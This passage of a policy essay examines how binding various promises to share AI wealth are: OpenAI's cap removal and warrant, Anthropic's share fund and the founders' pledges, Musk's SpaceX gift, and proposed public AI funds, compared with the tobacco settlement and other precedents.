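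The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount. At a $20 trillion valuation, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake in the company from 26 percent to 95 percent to match the old claim, and it's hard to believe that the other shareholders agreed to that. The filing lists the share rights at about a fifth of the value of the foundation's equity.

The answer also depends heavily on K. If K were $300 billion, the old claim would be worth more than the 26 percent stake once the company's value passed about $405 billion, which is less than OpenAI was worth at the closing. If K were $5 trillion, the company would have to be worth almost $6.8 trillion. K would also have grown with each new funding round, and faster if the caps rose by 20 percent a year. The 26 percent stake, meanwhile, shrinks whenever OpenAI issues shares to other people.

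Outsiders can't settle the matter because several terms remain secret:

- the caps that OpenAI negotiated with individual investors, and so the total of their claims
- the number of shares the warrant could bring, and the formula that decides it
- the value that OpenAI's advisers put on the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the warrant's economics in November 2025. OpenAI's public description still promises only "significant additional equity".

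### The case for the exchange and the case against it

OpenAI's main argument is that a large share of a well-funded company is worth more than all the surplus of one that falls behind. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI noted that training GPT-3, its 2020 model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training its first GPT model two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. By this argument, if OpenAI could not compete for money and staff, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI, and the nonprofit's right to the surplus would be worthless.

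The formula above leaves this out because it assumes the company would be worth the same under either structure. Suppose that K is $1 trillion and that OpenAI would have reached $2 trillion with the caps in place. The nonprofit would then have owned $1 trillion. For 26 percent to be worth as much, removing the caps would have to raise the company's value to about $3.85 trillion. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one if OpenAI would otherwise have lost most of its funding.

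The exchange also became much better for the nonprofit between the first plan and the last. Its proposed stake rose from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, although part of the increase reflects a higher valuation of the whole company. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified at a trial over OpenAI's structure, said the for-profit arm had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

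The critics reply that the nonprofit's wealth is the wrong comparison, since OpenAI had promised the public the whole surplus. Not For Private Gain would accept the exchange if the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, calculated from the financial projections OpenAI gives its investors, but it considers that unlikely. The group also regrets that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all if that was better for humanity.

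OpenAI's need for capital justifies some of the change but probably not all of it. If the parties had known in 2019 how much AGI would cost, they might well have agreed to looser caps for new investors. That reasoning does not apply to people who had already invested under the original caps. Advisor Perspectives (2025) named Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel among the early investors who stood to benefit if profits grew enough, and OpenAI had received their money years before. OpenAI may have needed their consent to move everyone into one class of stock, or it may have given them fewer shares because their old claims had a limit. Outsiders cannot check either explanation without the terms of the caps.

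### Who could have enforced the cap?

The nonprofit held the right to the surplus, so its board could enforce that right or exchange it for something else. The board unanimously approved the exchange on the advice of independent financial advisers. The people the money was meant to benefit had no vote and generally no right to sue.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, tried to enforce its founding promise himself. According to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), he applied unsuccessfully to California's attorney general to act as a relator, a private person who sues on the attorney general's behalf. In his own lawsuit, brought in 2024, he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI called the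 suit an attempt to sabotage a rival.

Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

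Musk had three years to sue, and OpenAI argued that he could not claim for harm before August 2021. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. That finding defeated two claims, and the third failed because it depended on one of them, according to FeedBagel's *Jury dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman*. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

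The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a legally enforceable promise. Musk might have lost on that question too. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had attached no conditions to his donations, which would leave him with no charitable trust to enforce. The verdict also does not settle whether removing the cap was lawful, since OpenAI removed it in 2025, after Musk had sued.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for promises about a distant windfall. In 2021 OpenAI had no great fortune, so a donor had little reason to start an expensive lawsuit about its structure. Musk had missed the deadline by the time there was enough money at stake to justify suing.

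Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general, Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Both could have gone to court over the restructuring, but they agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets firm terms on control and safety. The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the company needs the foundation's approval to change the mission or sell the business. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can block a model's release. The foundation must give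 the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its special shares. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The memorandum's financial requirements are much weaker. OpenAI stated that the exchange was financially fair to the nonprofit, and Bonta's decision not to object depended on that being true. But the memorandum does not require the foundation to keep a minimum stake or pay out a minimum amount. So if the foundation gave away very little for the next ten years, Bonta or a successor would have to argue that its directors had neglected their general duties. Outside a change of control, the memorandum also requires no notice before the foundation sells its ordinary shares or renegotiates the warrant, though general charity law still applies. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that Bonta's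 office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

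## How binding are the newer pledges of AI shares and fortunes?

OpenAI loosened an early promise because it needed money. In October 2026, when both already had a great deal of money, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of its stock, and Elon Musk said he would give a SpaceX share to every American child. Anthropic's seven founders had earlier promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares. The table separates completed legal transfers from pledges that are still only intentions.

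| Pledge | Transferred so far | Still an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, first 5% | 846.8 million shares, to a company that Anthropic owns | Passing the shares or their value to anyone else |
| Anthropic's fund, later additions | Nothing | Up to 2% more at each share-price milestone |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | No binding transfer | About 1.35 billion shares |
| Anthropic employees' gifts | Shares already donated, plus matching shares from the company | Gifts pledged but not yet made |
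| Musk's SpaceX shares | Nothing | Two shares per child in 2027 |

### The first 5 percent

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on October 18 and made the first contribution, 5 percent of the company's stock, conditional on stockholder approval. The company has since transferred the shares, so stockholders presumably approved. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus of November 19, puts the transfer at 846,840,960 shares. At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth about $70.3 billion, or almost $9 for each person on Earth.

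Anthropic announced the gift a month before the public could buy its shares, which made it easier for the directors to justify.

But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A parent company can generally control what such a subsidiary does with its assets, and can take them back, unless a contract or the subsidiary's own rules prevent it. Until the fund gives the shares to somebody else, Anthropic's stockholders still own them indirectly. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is more secure in this respect because the foundation is a separate nonprofit that two attorneys general supervise.

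Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs. This flexibility could be useful, since a charity may struggle to justify paying a large group of people who aren't all in need. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. However, an LLC has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year, and state attorneys general have much less power over it than over a charity.

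An LLC can also change its priorities without breaking any promise. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set one up in 2015 and said they would give 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives. Education was among its first priorities, but it later concentrated on biology. Chan had also founded a free school for low-income families, which depended on the couple's money. In 2025 the school announced that it would close, and the families had no right to continued funding.

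### How much more could the fund receive?

In October, Anthropic said its board could add 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". It didn't give the baseline or explain how to count the increases. If each step were half the baseline, a tenfold rise would contain 18 steps, and the fund could receive up to 5 + 18 × 2 = 41 percent. If each step were 50 percent above the previous one, the same rise would contain only five, since five steps multiply the value by 7.6 and six by 11.4, and the maximum would be 15 percent. For a company worth $15 trillion, the two readings differ by $3.9 trillion.

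The prospectus specified the smaller amount. According to 日本時事新聞, the first milestone is 50 percent above the $83 offer price, and each later one is 50 percent above the one before.

| Share price | Multiple of the offer price | Maximum under the actual rule | Maximum if each step were half the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
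| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

These percentages don't account for new shares increasing the total. With the larger total, the last row would be about 14 and 33 percent, even if the fund never gave anything away and Anthropic issued no shares to anyone else.

The milestones now depend on the share price, whereas the October announcement referred to the company's value. Selling new shares makes a company more valuable even if the share price stays the same, so that kind of growth won't bring the fund closer to a milestone.

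The stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the ten trading days before the contribution must also be above it. A short surge won't count, because the price has to stay high for more than four months. A board that waits too long may lose its chance if the price falls.

Even then, the board can decline to contribute. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to executive pay at technology companies, which often give their leaders more shares as the company's value rises. But an executive who meets the target usually has a contract and can sue for the shares, while the public has no such contract with Anthropic.

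Skipping a contribution also becomes more tempting as the company grows. Two percent of about 18 billion shares is about 360 million shares, worth about $45 billion at the first milestone and more than $200 billion at the fifth. But moving shares into a subsidiary costs stockholders nothing until the fund gives them away. The board may therefore find it easy to add shares to the fund and much harder to give them away. Alaska similarly left its principal alone but cut the dividend.

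### Who decides where the money goes?

Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. The prospectus partly answers the first question. Anthropic's board controls payments until it approves governance rules for the fund, after which the fund's managers will decide on them. The first four managers are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

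All four are Anthropic insiders. The Amodeis also sit on the board that decides whether the fund gets more shares, and Shah's trust elects most of that board. The founders have a personal interest in when the fund sells, because heavy selling could lower the value of their own stock. They may well put the public first, but nobody independent of Anthropic can overrule them if they don't.

The fund resembles a resource fund with optional deposits and no rule for withdrawals. It also has no group of claimants yet, because Anthropic hasn't said who will receive the money. Anthropic has promised more detail on the fund's governance in the coming months. The commitment would be much stronger if the rules required a fixed yearly payment to independent organizations and allowed those organizations to sue for it.

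The fund's shares have no votes, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when an unaffiliated party receives them. Charities could therefore vote at stockholder meetings, though they couldn't outvote the founders.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly to the company. The fund hasn't faced that test, because creating it took no cash out of the business.

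### The founders' 80 percent

Anthropic's founders made their pledge *ex ante*, when they started the company and their shares weren't yet worth much. It has since become far more expensive to keep. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts the founders' combined holdings at roughly 1.69 billion shares. Eighty percent of those shares were worth $79.4 billion at the last private price and $112 billion at the offer price, and are worth about $149 billion at $110 a share.

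The Anthropic founders' giving pledge has no legal force. The listing documents describe the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The promises leave the timing, amounts and recipients open, and founders may take taxes and market conditions into account. The documents also warn investors that charities might sell the donated shares and push the price down.

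The founders have less reason than most billionaires to back out. After giving away 80 percent, each would keep shares worth about $4 billion on average at the offer price. They also wouldn't have to give up control. According to Sataua, a founder who keeps 2 percent of the ordinary shares held at the listing still helps decide how the founders' controlling share votes. At many companies, founders lose some control when they give away stock, which is a strong reason to wait.

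Delay is the bigger danger, because the pledge has no deadline and a founder who expects the stock to rise can always argue that waiting will produce a larger gift. Founders could also keep their promise by giving the shares to private foundations they run themselves. The money would then be set aside for charity, but the founders would still decide when to spend it and on what.

Two early investors have already gone further. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They can no longer decide to keep the money, whatever the shares are worth now. Anthropic's founders could do the same with part of their stock.

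### Employees' gifts and the company match

When Anthropic's employees commit shares to charity, the company adds shares of its own. About half of employees take part, according to 日本時事新聞. The match cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent of its operating expenses. Although the expense is non-cash, Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats it as a real cost to shareholders because each matching share slightly reduces everyone else's stake in the company.

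Anthropic's donation match is a useful commitment device because it rewards employees for giving shares up early. Someone who donates 1,000 shares today sends 2,000 to charity, and generally can't take any of them back. Anthropic reportedly offered some early employees three shares for each one they gave, but offered later recruits only one for one, on up to a quarter of their stock. The company had less need to attract people this way as its shares became more valuable.

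A completed gift can still take years to reach anyone. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants. Donors give up ownership of the money but generally face no deadline for recommending grants. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic says the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee program together commit about 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the founders for about 8, which leaves about 7 for employees and matching shares. These commitments are not equally secure, since the founders' pledges are revocable and the fund's shares are still inside the company. 日本時事新聞 lists two batches of matching shares for 2026, which total 58.6 million shares, or about 0.3 percent of the company.

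### Musk's shares for children

On October 19, Musk promised to give every "kid" in America one of his own SpaceX shares in 2027. *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) valued the gift at nearly $11 billion. Shortly before the pledge, he had urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public, according to *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share* (Nitzberg, 2026). By late November he had raised the promise to two shares per child, according to *Elon Musk Pledges Two SpaceX Shares For Every American Child* (Reuters, 2026). At October's price, two shares for each of some 73 million children would be worth about $22 billion, or roughly $300 per child.

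Musk doesn't need other shareholders' consent to give away his own stock. But a child who receives nothing would probably have no legal claim against him. He would also have to decide, for example, who counts as a child, who holds the shares for a two-year-old and whether the family may sell them immediately.

In other respects, Musk's promise is more precise than the founders' pledge. It specifies a number of shares, a group of recipients and a year, so by January 2028 everyone will know whether he kept it. Millions of parents will be expecting the shares, and many of them vote. Once a child owns the shares, Musk can't take them back. However, the gift would go only to Americans, and if SpaceX later earned an enormous windfall, the promise would give the children nothing beyond the rise in value of their two shares.

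Musk's past giving is a reason for caution. In October 2021 he offered to sell $6 billion of Tesla stock if the UN's World Food Programme could explain how the money would solve world hunger. The agency published a spending plan. That November he gave about $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to his own foundation. The foundation distributed hundreds of millions of dollars less than the legal minimum for 2023, though the law allowed it to make up the difference the following year.

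### How often do billionaires keep such promises?

The closest comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Like the pledge Anthropic's founders made, it is morally but not legally binding. Musk signed in 2012.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that favors higher taxes on the rich, examined how much the American signers had given. Of the 22 who had died, 8 had given away at least half of their wealth. Among the living people who signed in 2010, the institute credited only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, with doing the same. Thirty-two of the original 57 signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166 percent after inflation. The original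 signers had given an estimated $206 billion, but about 80 percent of it had gone to private foundations, which may hold the money for decades.

The Giving Pledge called the study misleading and said it left out major kinds of giving. The objection is partly fair, because outsiders can't see every gift, especially anonymous ones and those made through donor-advised funds. The results for living signers are also weak evidence of broken promises, since the pledge allows them to wait until they die.

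Rising wealth can also make a generous donor look worse. Suppose someone with $10 billion gives away $4 billion and the other $6 billion triples in value. That person has given away 40 percent of the original fortune but only 18 percent of the $22 billion total of gifts and remaining wealth. This partly excuses the signers, but it also shows how donations can fall behind a promised percentage when wealth grows quickly, and AI fortunes could grow much faster than the signers' did.

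The signers who died are the best evidence, because they have no time left to give. Eight of the 22 kept their pledge, or 36 percent, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 57 percent. Anthropic's founders promised 80 percent rather than half, which is harder. But they made the promise before they were rich and can keep it without losing control of the company, so a guess that each founder has about a one in three chance of keeping it may be a little too low. Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" but thinks the sense of peril and promise around AI could make its donors move faster.

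A legally binding pledge might do better. Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to sign a contract to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Its members have pledged around $10 billion and donated more than $1 billion. Members owe nothing until they sell, and many startups fail before then, so the gap between those figures doesn't show how often members break their pledges. Comparing the money due with the money paid would be a fairer test. The contract sets the percentage and when it must be paid while the founder still has little to lose. Anthropic's founders also settled the percentage early, but they can still choose when, or whether, to pay.

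## Would a public fund holding AI shares be safe from later governments?

If an AI company hands shares to the government, later governments will decide each year whether to keep the company's promise, instead of its managers. They can sell the shares, borrow against them or spend the income on something else, and they will usually have a use for the money. The largest American proposal, by Senator Bernie Sanders, would create a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), enough to cover almost four years of federal deficits at the 2025 level.

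### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI published a set of policy ideas on April 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). One was a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI left open where the fund would get its money, and called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

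Sam Altman has separately suggested getting the fund's shares through a tax. According to Gardels, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares each year. If they issued new shares to pay it and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and about half after 28.

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated a simpler plan, in which each leading AI company would give 5 percent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own offer at 1 to 5 percent and says the company had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. Both articles describe talks rather than an agreement. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought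 in October, 5 percent of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would send each person about $9 a year.

President Trump also endorsed the general idea in June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But so far his administration has acquired shares one deal at a time. By December it held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has raised the possibility of adding Nvidia, but as of December 1 he had not proposed it to the company, and nobody had disclosed a size, price or timeline, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

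Government shareholdings are not a public wealth fund, since no citizen has a right to any of the income. Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that "no formal fund exists" and that an executive order cannot create one (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

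### What Sanders's bill would guarantee

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics, so it would cover chipmakers as well as developers. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

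Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of its equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving every existing investor's percentage. Whenever the company later issued shares to employees or investors, it would owe the government an equal number, to keep the government's stake at half.

The government would receive half of every class of stock, so founders could not keep control through special voting shares. A seven-member commission would cast all of the government's votes and elect as many directors as they allowed. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

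The bill protects the fund's shares from sale less than its summary suggests. It prohibits payments from the fund that would *require* a sale, but it does not ban sales in general. Roll Call nevertheless reports that the fund could not sell its stock. The commission could apparently sell shares for another reason, such as its duty to manage the fund with "financial solvency" in mind.

The payment rule has a larger gap because the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less administrative costs. An authorization permits spending but does not release any money, so Congress would still have to approve the payment every year, as Alaska's legislature must with its dividend. The bill also lists several uses for the money, including direct payments, health care, education and housing, but sets no share for any of them, so Congress could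 comply with the law without ever paying people directly.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. But Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. For the government to receive $350 billion from its half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, more than all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. If dividends fell short, Congress would have to pay citizens less or find a way to sell shares.

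The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may not hold, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A later Congress could also abolish the commission.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, still showed it in committee in August. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

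### Where the tobacco money went

American states have already received large, continuing payments from the tobacco industry, meant to make up for the harm it caused. In the 1990s they sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sold cigarettes in the United States.

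Many of the officials and health groups behind the lawsuits expected the states to spend a good part of the settlement money on preventing smoking. The agreement did not require it, so each legislature could decide for itself. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 the 46 states allocated about 30 percent of the money to health care, 23 percent to budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent to tobacco control.

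The health spending was arguably faithful to the lawsuits, since the states had sued over medical bills. The low spending on prevention is harder to excuse. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlements and tobacco taxes in fiscal 2024 and spend 2.8 percent of it, or $728.6 million, on prevention. That was less than a quarter of the amount the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended.

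Some states sold bonds and promised to repay them out of their future yearly tobacco payments. South Carolina, Wisconsin, New Jersey, New York, California, Rhode Island, Iowa, Louisiana, Virginia, Ohio, Michigan and West Virginia all did this with some or all of their payments. Wisconsin raised about $1.3 billion in 2002 and used it to cover a budget deficit. These bond sales provided about $16 billion of the $52.6 billion that the 46 states received from 2000 to 2005.

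In 2007 Rhode Island raised $197 million from bonds that promised investors $2.8 billion in 2052. Over 45 years, that is an interest rate of about 6 percent a year, which is not outrageous for a risky bond. States could also argue that they were passing a risk to investors, because tobacco companies would pay the states less if Americans smoked less. A greater problem than the terms is that one set of legislators spent money that would otherwise have been available to the next ten or twenty.

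A few states tried to protect their prevention money, with very different results:

| State | Protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Endowments created by statute in 1999 | The legislature took about $1 billion in 2003 to close a deficit |
| Ohio | A foundation and endowment created by statute in 2000 | The legislature abolished the foundation in 2008 and redirected about $230 million |
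| Oklahoma | A trust written into the state constitution in 2000 | Voters refused in 2020 to cut its share of the payments |

Oklahoma's amendment sends three-quarters of the state's settlement payments to an endowment that can spend only its earnings. In 2020 the legislature asked voters to cut that share to one-quarter and use the rest for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. About 59 percent voted no, even though the cause was sympathetic. This is a better test of constitutional protection than Alaska's principal has had, because Oklahoma's politicians tried to get the money and failed.

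The settlement also sent more than $1 billion directly to a new private charity, now called Truth Initiative, which still campaigns against smoking and vaping. No legislature had to approve its budget. But most of the payments stopped after 2003, because the companies owed them only if they kept almost the entire cigarette market.

### Can one Congress bind the next?

Ohio's prevention foundation tried to protect part of its endowment from the legislature by moving it to the national charity. In 2010 the state's supreme court ruled for the legislature, finding that the original law had not created an irrevocable trust. A legislature can generally pass a law abolishing a fund that an earlier law created.

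The same principle applies to Congress. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". This protects democracy, because otherwise a majority about to lose an election could make its policies permanent. But Marshall also recognized that repealing a law cannot always undo what people acquired while it was in force. Georgia's legislature had sold a huge area of land in a corrupt deal, the next legislature had canceled the sale, and by then some of the land belonged to buyers who had done nothing wrong. The Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from them.

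A promise of future payments usually gives people no such protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), a man who had paid into Social Security for 19 years lost his pension because the government had deported him. The Supreme Court upheld the decision because Congress had reserved the right to change the program and workers did not own their future benefits. A yearly AI dividend from the Treasury would probably have the same weakness. Four devices would protect people better, though each has a drawback.

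| Device | What a later Congress could still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in individual accounts | Tax them, or take them and pay compensation | Owners can sell, and people born later are left out |
| Private trust | Tax its income | Voters cannot replace the trustees |
| Contract with the government | Break it and pay damages | Somebody must have a reason to sue |
| Constitutional amendment | Propose another amendment | Very hard to adopt or correct |

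**Individual accounts** would make each citizen's share private property. If Congress took the shares, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for them. The administration may prefer something like this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership of US AI*, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump favored "pre-distribution", which means giving people assets in advance instead of cash later. But someone who needs rent money may sell the shares before any windfall arrives. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would leave poor families with wealth they cannot use. The accounts would also spread the shares' votes among hundreds of millions of people, and each new generation would need new shares.

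Private ownership does not fully protect assets in a crisis. Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts in 2008, acquiring more than $20 billion in assets, and promised the owners state pensions in return.

A **private trust** would hold the shares for the public under trustees who have a legal duty to follow its terms. Sanders's bill calls its fund a "trust fund", but it would be an account in the Treasury, and Congress could change its purpose. For stronger protection, the companies would have to transfer the shares directly to trustees outside the government. Congress could still tax the trust. In 2017 it imposed a 1.4 percent tax on the investment income of the richest private universities, and in 2025 it raised the top rate to 8 percent. The trustees' independence from politicians would also leave voters with no easy way to remove them if they spent the money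 badly.

A **contract** makes the government liable for damages if it breaks its promise. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew the treatment in 1989. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government was free to change the rules but owed damages for breaking its contracts. An AI company could similarly give shares on the condition that the government pay a fixed part of the income to citizens. But the company loses nothing if the government keeps the money, so it may not sue a government that also regulates it. The contract could instead send the shares to a named charity if Congress diverted the income. The charity would then monitor every appropriation closely, and might be overzealous, because it would profit from finding a breach.

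Only a **constitutional amendment** can bind Congress. It requires a two-thirds vote in both houses and approval by 38 states, and no amendment has been both proposed and ratified since 1971. By the time 38 states agreed on how to divide AI wealth, they would probably know who had won. An amendment could also lock in a mistake, such as a payout rate too high for the fund to sustain.

Individual accounts and private trusts have an advantage over the other two. A company can set them up while its shares are still cheap, and they do not depend on a future Congress to keep approving payments. To end them, Congress would have to take something away from its owners, which is harder than failing to approve a payment.

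### Would the government go easy on companies it owns?

Critics object that a public fund would compromise the government's regulation of AI. DeHaven says of AI companies that the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", and he doubts that it could do this neutrally while owning their shares. Lincicome (2026), also writing for Cato, argues in *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga* that conflicts are inevitable once the government takes part in a market it also regulates.

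If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. Its yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person, which voters would notice. With a 5 percent stake in the same companies, the payment would fall by only about $10. The people who protect a fund from raids because they receive its payments could therefore also become a lobby against regulating AI, and that lobby would be stronger if the fund were more generous.

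States faced a small version of this conflict after the tobacco settlement. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment to the states. Dozens of states then asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

Yet a financial interest can influence a regulator without controlling it. States raised cigarette taxes many times after the 1998 tobacco settlement and banned smoking in many workplaces and restaurants, even though falling cigarette sales reduced their settlement payments. Those sales have dropped by more than half. Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but it taxes oil profits at 78 percent and has charged oil producers a carbon tax since 1991.

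The government already has a financial interest in AI companies, because the federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of their taxable profits. Owning 5 percent of the shares would raise its claim on each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25, and owning half would raise it to about 60. The existing tax interest is therefore a good reply to the critics for OpenAI's proposal, but a rather weak one for Sanders's.

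Sanders replies instead that ownership would give the public more power to restrain AI companies. According to Roll Call, he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. His bill would allow the government's directors to put public safety and worker welfare ahead of profit, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. That could work if the commissioners cared about safety. But a less careful commission could use the same votes to push companies to move faster, and the president would appoint the commissioners.

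The government's stake in Intel is the most direct evidence, and it supports the critics. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government 9.9 percent of the company. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which include advice that "rejection will have consequences". The board was also to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. Those customers could otherwise have gone to Intel's rivals, so a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favor it over others. An equal stake in every large AI company would remove that reason, but the government would still have an interest in the whole industry's profits.

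Nonvoting shares held by an outside trust would reduce the conflict further, because officials could neither direct the companies nor spend the income. But the public would give up the control that Sanders wants, and safety would depend on ordinary regulation. Citizens might still vote against rules that would reduce their payments.

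## Have states kept promises to share gains with other states?

Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, so people in other countries would have to rely on a promise from a foreign government. Governments have previously promised to share minerals on the ocean floor, Covid-19 vaccines and money for dealing with climate change. They delivered the vaccines and the climate money late and in disputed amounts. The minerals are the closest precedent for AI, because states agreed to share them before anyone had mined any.

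### The common heritage of mankind

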